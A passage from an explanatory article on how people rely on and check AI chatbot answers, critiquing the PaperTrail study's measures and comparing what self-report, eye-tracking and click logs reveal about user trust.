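PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they didn't edit its draft more, and their confidence in the result was about the same. Over half of the participants mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes per task. One said they had depended on the AI more and checked it less because they lacked time. Others complained about slow responses and a cluttered screen. As in the maze experiments, people seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit. These participants were unpaid volunteers with no stake in the drafts.

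The experiment may make the gap between trust and behaviour look larger than it is. PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, but the reliance score measured changes to a separate draft. To act on their lower trust, people had to suspect that the draft had similar faults and then find them. Someone who checked a sentence and found it correct would also get the same score as someone who never looked. One participant made no edits but questioned the chatbot to verify its answers, and would have scored 1.

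The team also didn't measure whether the lower trust was better justified. An answer that leaves out some of a paper's claims isn't necessarily wrong, and a screen full of red cards might make people distrust a good summary.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because they had finished quickly without using the tool's features. That is reasonable when testing how well a tool works for people who use it, but measuring its effect in practice would also require counting people who ignore it.

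### What self-report, gaze and logs can each establish

Eye-tracking data and click logs are most conclusive when they show that someone didn't look at or open something. A physician who never looked at an explanation can't have used it, and a user who never opened a panel can't have been persuaded by its contents. Evidence that someone did look or click is harder to interpret. A physician whose gaze rests on a sentence may be thinking about the patient, and a user may click to check something, to find something to cite, or by mistake.

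A log can record that a user left the reasoning closed, but only self-report can explain why. She may have already known the answer, found the last trace unreadable or trusted the system. The first case needs no remedy, and the other two need different ones. Self-report is also the only direct measure of confidence, but it is an unreliable measure of how much people read, as the physicians' ratings showed.

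Even by combining the three, researchers cannot tell whether a user's confidence is justified unless they also know what evidence the user had, or at least which answers were right. Nagendran and colleagues knew which advice was unsafe because they had written it. Neither Anthropic nor Biswas and Lin recorded whether the chatbots' answers were correct, so some of the users who questioned nothing may have received only correct answers.
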